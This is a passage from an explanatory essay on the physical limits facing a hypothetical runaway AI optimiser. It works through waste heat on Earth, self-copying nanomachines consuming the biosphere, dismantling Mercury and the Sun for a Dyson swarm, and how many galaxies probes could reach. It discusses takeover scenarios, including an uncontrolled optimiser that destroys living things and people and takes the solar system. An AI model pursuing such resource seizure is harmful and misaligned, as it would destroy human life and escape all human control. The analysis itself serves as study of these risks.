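An optimiser could also change the other terms in the balance. By reflecting away 1% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, it could make room for 1.2 × 10^15 watts of waste heat with no overall warming. It could also get rid of heat through very hot radiators, since a square metre at 1,000 K radiates about 57,000 watts, although the air above would absorb some of that. So the limit applies to a planet more or less as it is now, not to one that an optimiser has rebuilt to lose heat. (An industry that can shade a planet could presumably also work in space.)

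Suppose Clip stops at the 1% mark. Making steel from ore now takes about 20 million joules per kilogram, so Clip could make steel about a thousand times as fast as the world's steelworks do. The top kilometre of the continents holds roughly 2 × 10^19 kg of iron, and turning it into 2 × 10^22 paperclips would take Clip about 10,000 years. If Clip let the surface get as hot as boiling water, it could finish in 60 years.

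With the same 1.2 × 10^15 watts, Proof could check 4 × 10^25 lines a second on hardware that uses a million times the Landauer limit. Bliss could use that power to run 6 × 10^13 living brains without bodies, or about 7,000 for each person now alive. The Sun's whole output would allow about 300 billion times as much in each case.

### What it takes to build atom by atom

Squiggles, computronium and hedonium would all need much finer manufacturing than paperclips. The engineer Eric Drexler estimated that machines that build things by placing individual atoms or molecules would typically give off about 100 million joules (100 MJ) of heat per kilogram of carbon-rich product, if saving energy wasn't a main aim of the design.

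A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so 100 MJ per kilogram is 2 × 10^-18 joules per atom. The strongest chemical bonds between two atoms have an energy of about 1.6 × 10^-18 joules. A machine that gives off 100 MJ of heat per kilogram therefore loses slightly more than the energy of a strong bond for every atom it places, much as if it let the atoms snap together and recovered none of the energy they released.

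Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory if nearly every step were reversible. That is 2 × 10^-21 joules per atom, slightly less than the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at 300 K. A machine this efficient could only rarely sort a random mixture of atoms or correct a mistake, because both erase information. No design for one was known in 2000, and *Nanomedicine, Volume I* reports a remark by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that essentially all proposals at the time were quite dissipative.

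These figures cover only waste heat. The machine must also take in any energy stored in the product, which is about 33 MJ per kilogram for diamond made from carbon dioxide.

Machines this small could overheat the planet without taking up much room. *Nanomedicine* puts the heat from manipulator arms in continuous use at about 10^9 watts per cubic metre. At that rate, a solid cube of working arms, 106 metres on a side, would produce 1.2 × 10^15 watts, enough to reach the 1% mark. Drexler's tiny electric motors could handle over 10^15 watts per cubic metre, according to a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *More energy*. About 100 cubic metres of them could therefore handle as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Drexler added that the need for cooling would presumably prevent even one cubic metre of them from running continuously.

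### Machines that eat the biosphere

In the 1980s Drexler warned that self-copying machines might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast it could happen. He expected such machines to consume mainly living things rather than rock, because living things contain both carbon for making new machines and chemical energy to power the work.

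If one machine took about 100 seconds to copy itself, and its copies did the same, they could convert all the carbon in living things in about two hours if nothing slowed them down. Freitas considered several possible limits on this speed and found that waste heat mattered much more than the others. Machines drifting on the wind from a single release site would need about a month to cover the globe, but from 100 million sites they would need only minutes. A shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower for the designs that existed then.

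Freitas calculated how long the last doubling would have to take, when half the machines already exist and each makes one more copy:

t_last = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P_sun)

E is the heat that the last doubling releases, T is the highest surface temperature the machines allow, and P_sun is the power from sunlight. The denominator is the rate at which the Earth can radiate waste heat at that temperature, in addition to the Sun's heat. Each earlier doubling releases half as much heat as the next and so takes half as long. The whole heat-limited phase therefore lasts 1 + ½ + ¼ + … times t_last, or twice t_last.

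For simplicity, Freitas treated the Earth as nearly black and ignored the greenhouse effect, which gives a starting temperature of 281 K. He took the mass of all living things to be 5 × 10^15 kg. At 100 MJ per kilogram, E is 5 × 10^23 joules. For warming to stay within about 4 K, the last doubling must take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 19 months. If the surface reaches 300 K, the last doubling takes about 10^7 seconds, or four months. In that case, heat starts to slow the machines when they make up only 0.001% of the mass of living things, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

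Freitas's abstract gives about 20 months for the whole process, but that is the time for the last doubling alone, so by his own rule the total should be about 40 months. He also overestimates the heat, which makes the process look too slow. Drexler's 100 MJ is for each kilogram of *product*, but Freitas applied it to every kilogram of living matter. Only the carbon, about 23% of that matter by weight, ends up in the machines, and the last doubling makes only half of the machines. Correcting for both divides the heat from that doubling by nearly nine.

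Biologists have also revised their estimates of the amount of living matter. Freitas used 1.1 × 10^15 kg of carbon, but in 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated 5.5 × 10^14 kg, half as much. The table gives the time for the last doubling, so the whole heat-limited phase takes twice that long.

| Highest surface temperature | Freitas at 100 MJ/kg | Freitas at 0.1 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg, with the newer biomass figure | The same, counting only heat from making the product |
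|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K | 19 months | 14 hours | 10 months | 32 days |
| 300 K | 4 months | 3 hours | 8 weeks | 6 days |
| 373 K | 2 weeks | 20 minutes | 1 week | 21 hours |

The figures in the last column may be too low because they leave out any heat from breaking up the living matter that the machines don't use. Burning all of that matter would release about as much heat as making the machines. Even with this added heat, conversion would take only a few months if warming were kept within 4 K.

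### How much protection heat gives

Freitas concluded that vigilant authorities could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, found this conclusion much less convincing than Freitas's calculations. The 20-month figure is based on machines working slowly enough to keep global warming too small to notice, but Finney pointed out that people would notice the loss of New York. Machines trying to hide would also need to waste as little energy as possible, so the energy figure for designs that don't try to save energy shouldn't be applied to them. At 10 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's seven months becomes about three weeks.

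Finney thought 10 MJ was a modest assumption because plants, by Freitas's figures, use 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take in. This comparison doesn't really work. Wood is about half carbon and releases 19 MJ per kilogram when it burns, so 38 MJ is roughly the energy that plants store with each kilogram of carbon, not the heat they waste. Finney's main point still holds, since Drexler's theoretical minimum is a hundredth of 10 MJ.

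Finney also objected that detecting the machines is not the same as stopping them. One defence Freitas described would use about 10^21 microscopic robots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. A world that could build such robots could surely build attackers that waste less heat than Freitas assumed.

Peter McCluskey made a more damaging objection in a mailing-list reply to Finney (2000), which was that the machines could kill living things without converting them quickly. They could turn 10% of what they eat into copies and store the other 90% in a "stomach" to digest later, which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster than Freitas's analysis suggests. McCluskey thought any limit should start from the least energy needed to disable living things, and he saw no reason to assume his example was the most dangerous strategy. If the machines converted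 only 1%, Freitas's 19 months would shrink to six days. Humans contain only about 0.01% of the carbon in living things, so a limit on how fast machines could convert the biosphere barely limits how fast they could kill people.

McCluskey also suggested moving heat away from places where the machines are still consuming matter. The oceans could absorb much of it. Warming all the seawater on Earth by one degree takes about 6 × 10^24 joules, so even Freitas's full 5 × 10^23 joules would warm it by less than a tenth of a degree. Freitas considered this possibility but argued that the heat would stay in the machines and the plants they were consuming, because air conducts heat badly and nearly all living matter is on land. That is a reasonable assumption for mindless goo. An optimiser that can plan could build pumps and pipes to move the heat, although spreading it through the whole ocean would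 be an enormous job.

Heat therefore only weakly limits a single burst of destruction, but it limits industry that keeps running much more. The ocean can absorb the heat from converting the biosphere once, whereas an optimiser that runs computers for centuries eventually has to radiate away all the heat they produce.

### Boiling the oceans

People sometimes say that an advanced AI would "boil the oceans". Taken literally, this means heating about 1.4 × 10^21 kg of water from roughly 4°C to 100°C and then evaporating it. The heating takes about 4 × 10^5 joules per kilogram and the evaporation about 2.3 × 10^6, so the total is around 3.6 × 10^27 joules, and 85% of it goes on evaporation. (This is approximate, partly because the steam would weigh about 260 times as much as the present atmosphere and would raise the boiling point of the water below it.)

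Boiling the oceans away would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in about nine seconds, or as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 950 years. Fusing the deuterium in seawater could release over 4,000 times as much.

The time needed to convert the Earth's surface depends on how much power the optimiser uses. It would take roughly a century if the waste heat were ten times the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and a year if it were nearly a thousand times. Most living things would be dead long before the water boiled. The conversion is physically possible, but only for an optimiser that runs industry on Earth at a vastly greater scale than today's and has no reason to keep the planet cool.

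### Data centres, and two alarming forecasts

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 billion watts. That power would have to double about 14 times to reach 1.2 × 10^15 watts, which is 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. If data-centre power grew by the same factor, it would reach 5% of absorbed sunlight and warm the surface by about 3 K before feedbacks, or by about 1 K if all the power came from solar panels.

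Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if human energy use grew by 15% a year, it could heat the Earth's surface to 373 K, which they call the "Kelvin Limit", in 67 years. Data-centre power has grown at about that rate over the last five years, but data centres account for less than 0.3% of human energy use. Total energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the 1960s.

If data centres alone grow at 15% a year, they reach the 1% mark in about 67 years and bring the surface to 373 K in about 100. Nachtrieb and Smith also seem to start from a temperature of about 254 K, which the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from 288 K would shorten their estimate from 67 years to 62. Neither correction changes the date much, because with exponential growth even a large error in the starting point shifts it only by decades.

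The main uncertainty is whether 15% growth could last, since a century of it would multiply data-centre power by over three million. Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons why growth might slow, including electricity prices and a shortage of training data. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, treats 67 years as an upper bound because the Earth would become uninhabitable well before 373 K. This is correct, since 6 K of warming would take only about 42 years on the same assumptions. But the post also assumes the calculation's energy figure covers only data centres, when it covers all human energy use.

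Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give a much shorter deadline. They start from 1.2°C of warming and treat 1.5°C as the point beyond which ecological collapse becomes irreversible. Based on how much heat they estimate the upper ocean absorbs per degree, the remaining 0.3°C of warming takes 1.42 × 10^23 joules. The Earth gains 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, so this would take 6.5 years. They suggest that runaway growth in AI could shorten this to four or five years.

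The arithmetic is correct, but it has very little to do with AI. Zhu and Zhu describe the heat the Earth gains each year as waste heat that it has not emitted. The Earth is gaining this heat because greenhouse gases trap it, as Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*. All human energy use gives off about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is 3% of the imbalance of 1.36 watts per square metre that Zhu and Zhu use. Data centres account for less than 0.01% of the imbalance, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat a minor factor at present.

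At 15% growth a year, data centres would give off about 1.9 × 10^19 joules over the next 6.5 years, which would bring the deadline forward by about eight hours. To bring it forward to five years from now, their power use would have to grow more than eightfold every year, until they used about 110 times as much energy as humanity does today.

The deadline is also doubtful. Dividing the heat this way implies warming of nearly 0.5°C a decade, but the measured rate has recently been closer to 0.3°C. Governments agreed on the 1.5°C goal because risks rise with temperature, and nobody has shown that the whole biosphere collapses at that level. An earlier paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), argues that the Earth has an absolute limit on how fast it can shed heat before ecosystems collapse, but never gives the limit a value. AI could still worsen climate change through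 the carbon dioxide from its power stations, which is a separate problem from waste heat.

In a more careful analysis, Balbi and Lingam assume that energy use grows by about 1% a year and that nearly all of it becomes heat. They conclude that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. Starting from today's waste heat of 0.04 watts per square metre, their formula gives 6 K of warming after about 620 years and 42 K after about 840. If machines somehow gave off only a tenth as much heat, this warming would be delayed by about 230 years. Balbi and Lingam don't predict that growth will continue for that long. A civilization might collapse, stop growing, or expand into space first.

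An optimiser could get there much faster than people would at 1% a year. Humanity's present energy use is about six doublings short of the 1% mark, and seven or eight more would bring the surface to the boiling point of water. An optimiser that started with today's energy supply and doubled it every year would reach that point in under 14 years, unless it moved most of its industry off the planet.

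## Using the planets and the Sun

An optimiser that moves its industry into space escapes the Earth's heat limit, because it can build as much radiator area as its material allows. It can also reach the Sun's full output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which the Earth catches less than a billionth. Collecting the rest takes an enormous area of equipment, and the planets are the obvious source of material.

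### What it takes to lift a planet apart

A planet's gravity pulls its pieces together, so taking it apart means lifting every piece out of the pull of all the others. For a planet of mass M and radius R, with the same density throughout, the energy needed is

U = 3GM²/(5R)

where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10^-11 in standard units. Lifting one kilogram off the surface takes GM/R joules. If every kilogram took that much, the total would be GM²/R, but the planet's pull weakens as it shrinks, which brings the average down to three-fifths.

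| Body | Mass in kg | Minimum energy in joules | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 7.3 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^30 | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^32 | 7 days |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^36 | 170 years |
| Sun | 2.0 × 10^30 | 2.3 × 10^41 | 19 million years |

Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release nine times the energy needed to take Mercury apart, but only 7% of the energy needed to take the Earth apart. The sunlight that the Earth absorbs would take about 60 million years to supply the full amount for the Earth.

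These are minimum figures. Real planets are densest in the middle, which raises the Earth's figure to about 2.5 × 10^32 joules. The formula also covers only lifting the material. Building things from it atom by atom, at Drexler's 100 million joules per kilogram, would take another day of the Sun's output for Mercury and 18 days for the Earth. No launcher turns all its energy into lift, so some of the energy would heat the planet while the optimiser was still dismantling it.

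### Mercury in 31 years

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture most of the light. The most realistic version is a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of separate collectors in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build one from Mercury, which is small, rich in metal and close to the Sun. (The timetable is in the preprint. The journal version cut most of it.)

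Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines use the power to mine rock and fling it into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. The new collectors beam their power back to Mercury, which pays for more launches. The calculation rests on four further assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as useful power.
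- A tenth of that power lifts material. The rest goes on processing it or is lost.
- Half of the planet's material is good enough for collectors.
- Turning the material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of the planet's orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years.

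A simplified version of the calculation shows where the time goes. Each square metre of collector provides about 300 watts for lifting. Launching the material for another square metre takes about 71 million joules, so a collector pays for its own replacement in under three days. Then comes the five-year wait. If A(t) is the collector area at time t, in years, the area grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A(t − 5)

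where k is about 134 per year. After the first few cycles this settles into growth of about 2.7-fold a year, and the job takes 35 years, near enough to the published 31 to test the assumptions.

| Time to turn material into a working collector | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 5 years | 35 years |
| 10 years | 62 years |
| 50 years | 240 years |

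The other assumptions matter less. If a hundredth of the power went into lifting instead of a tenth, the job would take 59 years. A starting array a thousand times larger would save only seven years.

### Heat, factories and collisions

Heat is a problem for the plan. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, points out that beaming a large share of the Sun's output at Mercury would melt the launchers. It calculates a surface temperature of 97,000 K for the Sun's entire output. That figure is too high, because most of the material has not yet been made into collectors when the last of the planet leaves, and by the simplified calculation the swarm then captures only about 0.4% of the sunlight. But if all the power the swarm delivers turned into heat at the surface, Mercury would still reach about 19,000 K, over three times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

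Suppose instead that the optimiser keeps the surface at a temperature its machines can stand, and that the launchers waste as much energy as they put into lifting. At 4,000 K, roughly the melting point of the most heat-resistant material known, Mercury takes about 50 years. At 2,000 K, where its rock and iron begin to melt, it takes 850 years, and at 1,000 K about 14,000. (One of the blog's suggested fixes is to boil the planet away with mirrors. Mirrors can't heat it to 97,000 K, though, because focused sunlight never makes anything hotter than the surface it came from.)

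The optimiser would do better to use less of the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the collectors to be mostly iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, weighing 8 grams per square metre, stretched over stiffer struts. Even if the struts made the collectors ten times heavier, the full swarm would need about 1% of Mercury's mass, or 2% if half the material is unusable. Launchers at 2,000 K could lift that much in under 30 years. The optimiser could also mine asteroids, which have almost no gravity. So heat is a serious obstacle to dismantling a planet quickly, but a much weaker one to capturing the Sun's light.

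The factories are harder to judge. The collector area must grow by a factor of 4 × 10^16, and the mines, launchers and factories must grow with it, but the plan accounts only for their energy. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything nature does and automate any task. They cite bacteria and acorns as evidence that self-copying machinery is possible, though neither makes computer chips. They also mention a far more cautious design that Freitas published in 1980, a fusion-powered probe that takes 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. The simplified calculation gives about 1,700 years for Mercury if the wait is 500 years instead of five.

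Sceptics also object that a plan like this needs everything to go right the first time. That objection is strong if the schedule is months but much weaker if it is centuries, because there is then plenty of time to fail and start again. If the machines can copy themselves at all, slow copying only delays the swarm.

A solid shell around the Sun would not stay in place, as Wright notes, so the structure has to be a swarm of collectors, which would block some of each other's light. If collectors with total area A follow random orbits at distance R, they catch the fraction 1 − e^(−A/4πR²) of the sunlight. Enough collectors to cover the sphere once would therefore catch only 63%, and three times as many would catch 95%. The optimiser could catch more by coordinating the orbits, which it would need to do anyway to avoid collisions. Collectors of one square kilometre each would number about 4 ×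 10^16, and the debris from one crash could cause others.

### Shells within shells

A collector must give off as much power in heat as it takes in from sunlight. That heat leaves at a temperature above that of deep space, so another machine farther out could use it. Robert Bradbury based a design on this idea and called it a *Matrioshka brain*, after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury (1999) responded to a complaint that the computers in such a design would heat each other. He said that each layer radiates only outwards, so its waste heat powers the next layer.

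Each layer has to be colder than the one inside it. In a steady state every shell passes on the whole 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a shell of radius R and temperature T radiates 4πR²σT⁴. A larger shell therefore radiates the same power at a lower temperature, with T proportional to 1/√R. A shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun radiates at about 390 K. At four times that distance the temperature is about 200 K, and at 1,550 times it is 10 K. The temperature can't fall below 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) gives this as the minimum temperature for the outermost swarm.

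The design seems to get extra computing for nothing, but at the Landauer limit it doesn't. By Wright's formula, a shell that takes in heat at temperature T_in and releases it at T_out can erase bits at a rate proportional to 1/T_out − 1/T_in. If the inner shell runs at T₁ and the outer one at T₂, the total is

(1/T₁ − 1/T_sun) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T_sun

which is exactly what the outer shell could do alone. The inner shell adds equipment and no computing.

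Nesting shells around a star helps if the energy per operation doesn't depend on temperature, which is roughly true of chips that run far above the Landauer limit. The same joule can then do work on one shell, turn into heat, and do work again on the next. Wright calculates that five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could do work equal to 3.6 times the energy the star supplies, while a single shell could never do more work than the energy supplied.

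Colder shells need far more material. Cooling the shell from 390 K to 10 K would let Proof erase about 40 times as many bits, but the shell would need 2.4 million times the area. Even if it were made of film weighing 8 grams per square metre, it would have twice the mass of all the planets. Doubling the mass of a large shell raises its rate of computing by only about a fifth, so an optimiser with limited material does best with a small, hot swarm close to the star.

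### Taking the Sun apart

A swarm leaves the Sun to burn at its natural rate, which from an optimiser's point of view wastes nearly all of the Sun's energy. In its ten billion years as a normal star, the Sun will radiate about 1.2 × 10^44 joules, while its mass-energy, mc², is 1.8 × 10^47 joules. Fusion therefore releases under 0.1% of the Sun's mass-energy, and most of the hydrogen outside the core never fuses.

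Some people who think about advanced AI expect it to "eat the Sun", turning its matter into computers, perhaps within 10,000 years. The Sun holds over 99.8% of the matter in the solar system. More mass-energy allows more speed and memory, and a reversible computer needn't use it up. They argue that an AI in sole control would take the Sun to compute more, since it could later rebuild the machines into something else. If several AIs were competing, each would fear that a rival would take it first. Because technology rarely goes backwards, they expect someone to do it eventually.

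Inferring computing power from mass is less reliable than it looks, because ordinary matter can't compute with most of its mass-energy. In addition, about 98% of the Sun is hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. The remaining 2% or so is still about 3 × 10^28 kilograms, roughly ten times the mass of all the planets. The reversible computer in Proof, running at the speed of today's processors, needed around 10^28 kilograms.

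The date has even less support. At the Sun's own output, lifting its mass would take about 19 million years. (Its matter is concentrated towards the centre, which more than doubles the energy needed compared with a uniform sphere, but the heat already in the gas could supply about half.) Finishing in 10,000 years would take nearly 2,000 times the Sun's power. The Sun has enough fuel for this, because fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than 5,000 kilograms of its mass. But if the waste heat equalled the energy used for lifting, radiators at 1,000 K would have to cover a sphere larger than Jupiter's orbit. Known physics doesn't rule that out, but nobody has a design that could do it.

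Critics also ask whether the Sun is more useful as it is, since an optimiser would end up fusing much of the hydrogen anyway. A middle course would be to remove about two-thirds of the Sun's mass and keep the removed hydrogen in reserve, leaving a dim red star that could burn for hundreds of billions of years or more. Others reply that people who kept control would probably refuse to let anyone alter the Sun, which may be true but doesn't apply to an optimiser that nobody controls.

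An optimiser would waste little by waiting. The Sun fuses about 600 billion kilograms of hydrogen a second, so a delay of 10,000 years would use up roughly one part in seven million of the Sun's hydrogen. An optimiser without a rival could therefore spend a very long time on research before the loss became significant.

### Data centres in orbit

The first computers built to run on sunlight in space may arrive soon. In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI, in a deal valuing the two at $1.25 trillion. The Los Angeles Times' *What to know about Elon Musk's merger of SpaceX* (2026) describes the plan behind the deal, which is to run AI on up to a million satellites in orbits where the Sun nearly always shines. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that the American communications regulator has approved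 the satellites over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The objections included the risk of collisions and of satellites that fail before anyone can dispose of them.

Jacobs reports in *Elon Musk merges xAI into SpaceX with plans for space-based AI infrastructure* that, by Musk's figures, launching a million tons of satellites a year with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton would add 100 gigawatts a year. That is nearly twice what all the world's data centres used on average in 2025. At 200 tons a flight, it would take about 14 launches a day. Musk has also mentioned a terawatt (10^12 watts) a year as a longer-term aim, and expects space to be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years. Experts doubt the timetable, citing radiation damage to chips, communication and heat disposal.

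Heat is difficult because a satellite has no air or water to carry it away. A flat radiator at 300 K emits about 830 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so shedding 100 kilowatts takes about 120 square metres. Generating that much power with solar panels that convert 20% of the light would take another 370 square metres. The radiator, panels and chips together can weigh no more than a ton. The International Space Station produces about as much power and weighs over 400 tonnes, although much of that mass is there to keep people alive.

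The table compares a million one-ton satellites, built to Musk's figures, with the finished Mercury swarm.

| | Million satellites | Mercury swarm | Swarm is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful power | 10^11 watts | 1.3 × 10^26 watts | 10^15 |
| Mass | 10^9 kg | 1.7 × 10^23 kg | 10^14 |
| Collector area | 370 km² | 4 × 10^16 km² | 10^14 |
| Radiator area at 300 K, for the useful power | 120 km² | 1.5 × 10^17 km² | 10^15 |

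Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026) says that Musk wants to build a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses its star's entire energy output. His million satellites would fall short of that by a factor of 10^15 to 10^16. Wright estimates that the solar panels already in orbit block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

Launching from the Earth at a steady rate can't close the gap. Adding a terawatt every year would take 380 trillion years, far longer than the Sun will last. If the total doubled every year, it would take 52 years, but factories and rockets built in space from material mined there would have to replace the Earth's. SpaceX's satellites don't copy themselves, so they are little evidence of when a swarm might become possible. Engineers could learn from them how to cool chips in a vacuum and keep crowded orbits safe.

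### What Clip, Proof and Bliss get from the solar system

Clip would use the planets' matter for paperclips as well as for its power station. The four rocky planets contain roughly 4 × 10^24 kilograms of iron, enough for 4 × 10^27 paperclips. Taking these planets apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in about 12 days, but waste heat would make the work take far longer. If Clip's launchers wasted as much energy as they put into lifting material, and Clip kept the Earth's surface at 2,000 K, dismantling the Earth would take about 15,000 years. If they wasted only 1% as much, it would take about 150 years.

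The Sun contains about 2.6 × 10^27 kilograms of iron, several hundred times more than those planets. Clip could in principle also fuse the Sun's hydrogen into iron, which releases energy at nearly every step. That would raise its limit to about 2 × 10^33 paperclips. Only massive stars do this now, and nobody knows how to do it in a factory.

The swarm supplies most of what Proof and Bliss need. For ordinary computing, they need very little planetary matter beyond the collectors and radiators. Their scores depend on how long the energy lasts, and the Sun has about five billion years left as a normal star. Dismantling it and fusing all its hydrogen to helium would release about 9 × 10^44 joules, about 15 times what it would otherwise radiate in that time.

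| Stage | Clip's paperclips | Lines Proof checks at the Landauer limit | Brain-seconds for Bliss in living tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface, with waste heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight | 2 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^48 | 10^31 |
| Full swarm and the four rocky planets | 4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^60 | 3 × 10^42 |
| Sun dismantled, its iron used and its hydrogen fused to helium | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^61 | 5 × 10^43 |

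The figures for Proof and Bliss are totals over five billion years in the first two rows, and over as long as the hydrogen lasts in the third. They assume that no energy is lost in collection. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency of one third, the swarm's totals would be a third as large. Converting all of the Sun's mass into usable energy would yield about 3,000 times what the swarm collects, but fusion can release at most about 1% of that energy.

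## Beyond the solar system: how much is in reach, and whether waiting pays

The Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, and an optimiser that can dismantle one solar system could send probes to do the same to others. Clip, Proof and Bliss all score roughly in proportion to the number of stars they control, so their totals depend mostly on how far the probes can travel. Distances here are in *light years*, the distance light travels in a year, or about 9.5 trillion kilometres.

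### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group. The space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. In the standard model of cosmology, the cause of this acceleration is *dark energy*, an unknown form of energy whose density stays the same as space expands.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that distances between galaxy groups will eventually double every 12 billion years, which limits how far a traveller can get. If the doubling time were exactly 12 billion years from now on, a light signal sent today would cross 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, measured on a map of the galaxies' present positions. Every gap would then be twice as wide, so the signal would cross only 4.3 billion light years of the map in the next 12 billion years, then 2.2 billion, and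 so on, never getting past a total of 17.3 billion. Ord's more exact figure, which accounts for the changing expansion rate, is 16.5 billion light years.

Astronomers can see much farther than any probe can go, because light from the Big Bang has already crossed 46.4 billion light years on the same map. The reachable volume is (16.5/46.4)³ of the visible volume, so less than 5% of the galaxies in view are still in reach. Those roughly 20 billion galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

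These figures are for travel at the speed of light. At half that speed, a probe gets half as far, and the volume it can reach is an eighth as large. Expansion also slows a coasting probe, which can lose up to half its range unless it keeps thrusting or stops and relaunches on the way. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a coasting probe may never leave the Milky Way.

### What is out there

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated the mass in a typical supercluster, a large collection of galaxy groups and clusters, and the mass that probes could reach at three speeds. Their distances are shorter than Ord's because they are for probes that coast after a single launch. The masses are in kilograms.

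| | One supercluster (radius 330 million light years) | Probes at 50% of light speed (4.0 billion) | At 80% (7.6 billion) | At 99% (13.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets and other solid matter | 3.9 × 10^42 | 7.5 × 10^45 | 5.0 × 10^46 | 2.7 × 10^47 |
| Stars, including dead ones | 2.7 × 10^45 | 5.2 × 10^48 | 3.5 × 10^49 | 1.9 × 10^50 |
| Black holes | 8.3 × 10^43 | 1.6 × 10^47 | 1.0 × 10^48 | 5.7 × 10^48 |
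| Gas within galaxies | 8.7 × 10^44 | 1.7 × 10^48 | 1.1 × 10^49 | 6.0 × 10^49 |
| Gas between galaxies | 4.7 × 10^46 | 8.9 × 10^49 | 5.9 × 10^50 | 3.2 × 10^51 |
| Dark matter | 2.8 × 10^47 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.6 × 10^51 | 1.9 × 10^52 |
| Total | 3.3 × 10^47 | 6.3 × 10^50 | 4.2 × 10^51 | 2.3 × 10^52 |

An optimiser may be able to use only a small fraction of the mass in reach. About 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas that may be too thin to collect. Stars make up less than 1%, and planets about one part in 85,000.

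The region in the first column would also need about 18 times the mass it contains for gravity to hold it together against the expansion of the universe, according to a rule that Sandberg and colleagues quote. If left alone, it will break up into separate clusters.

Suppose that the three optimisers use only stars and that other stars resemble the Sun. Clip collects the iron already in the stars, while Proof and Bliss fuse the hydrogen to helium. As before, Proof erases bits at the Landauer limit for 300 K, and Bliss grows living brains.

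| Region | Clip's paperclips | Lines Proof checks | Brain-seconds for Bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supercluster | 4 × 10^45 | 4 × 10^76 | 6 × 10^58 |
| Probes at 50% of light speed | 7 × 10^48 | 8 × 10^79 | 10^62 |
| At 80% | 5 × 10^49 | 5 × 10^80 | 8 × 10^62 |
| At 99% | 2 × 10^50 | 3 × 10^81 | 4 × 10^63 |

A dismantled Sun would supply about one part in 10^20 of the amount in the last row. Travellers would reach most of the galaxies they will ever reach fairly soon by cosmic standards. Ord finds that, at a constant speed, they would reach half of them within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, while many stars are still burning.

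### What a delay costs

The reachable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year each year. Since volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. This is about three galaxies a year.

| Delay before launch | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
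|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the Local Group |

An optimiser that has no rivals and values only the number of galaxies it reaches therefore has little reason to hurry. If a million years of research made its probes 0.01% faster, it would reach 0.03% more volume, which is more than it would lose by waiting. This comparison leaves out any lives forgone because of the delay. The stars it hasn't reached would lose very little of their mass by shining in the meantime. The calculation changes completely if a rival might reach those galaxies first.

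An optimiser that even mildly prefers early results has no reason to make the trip, as we saw with discounted objectives.

### The most that anyone could compute

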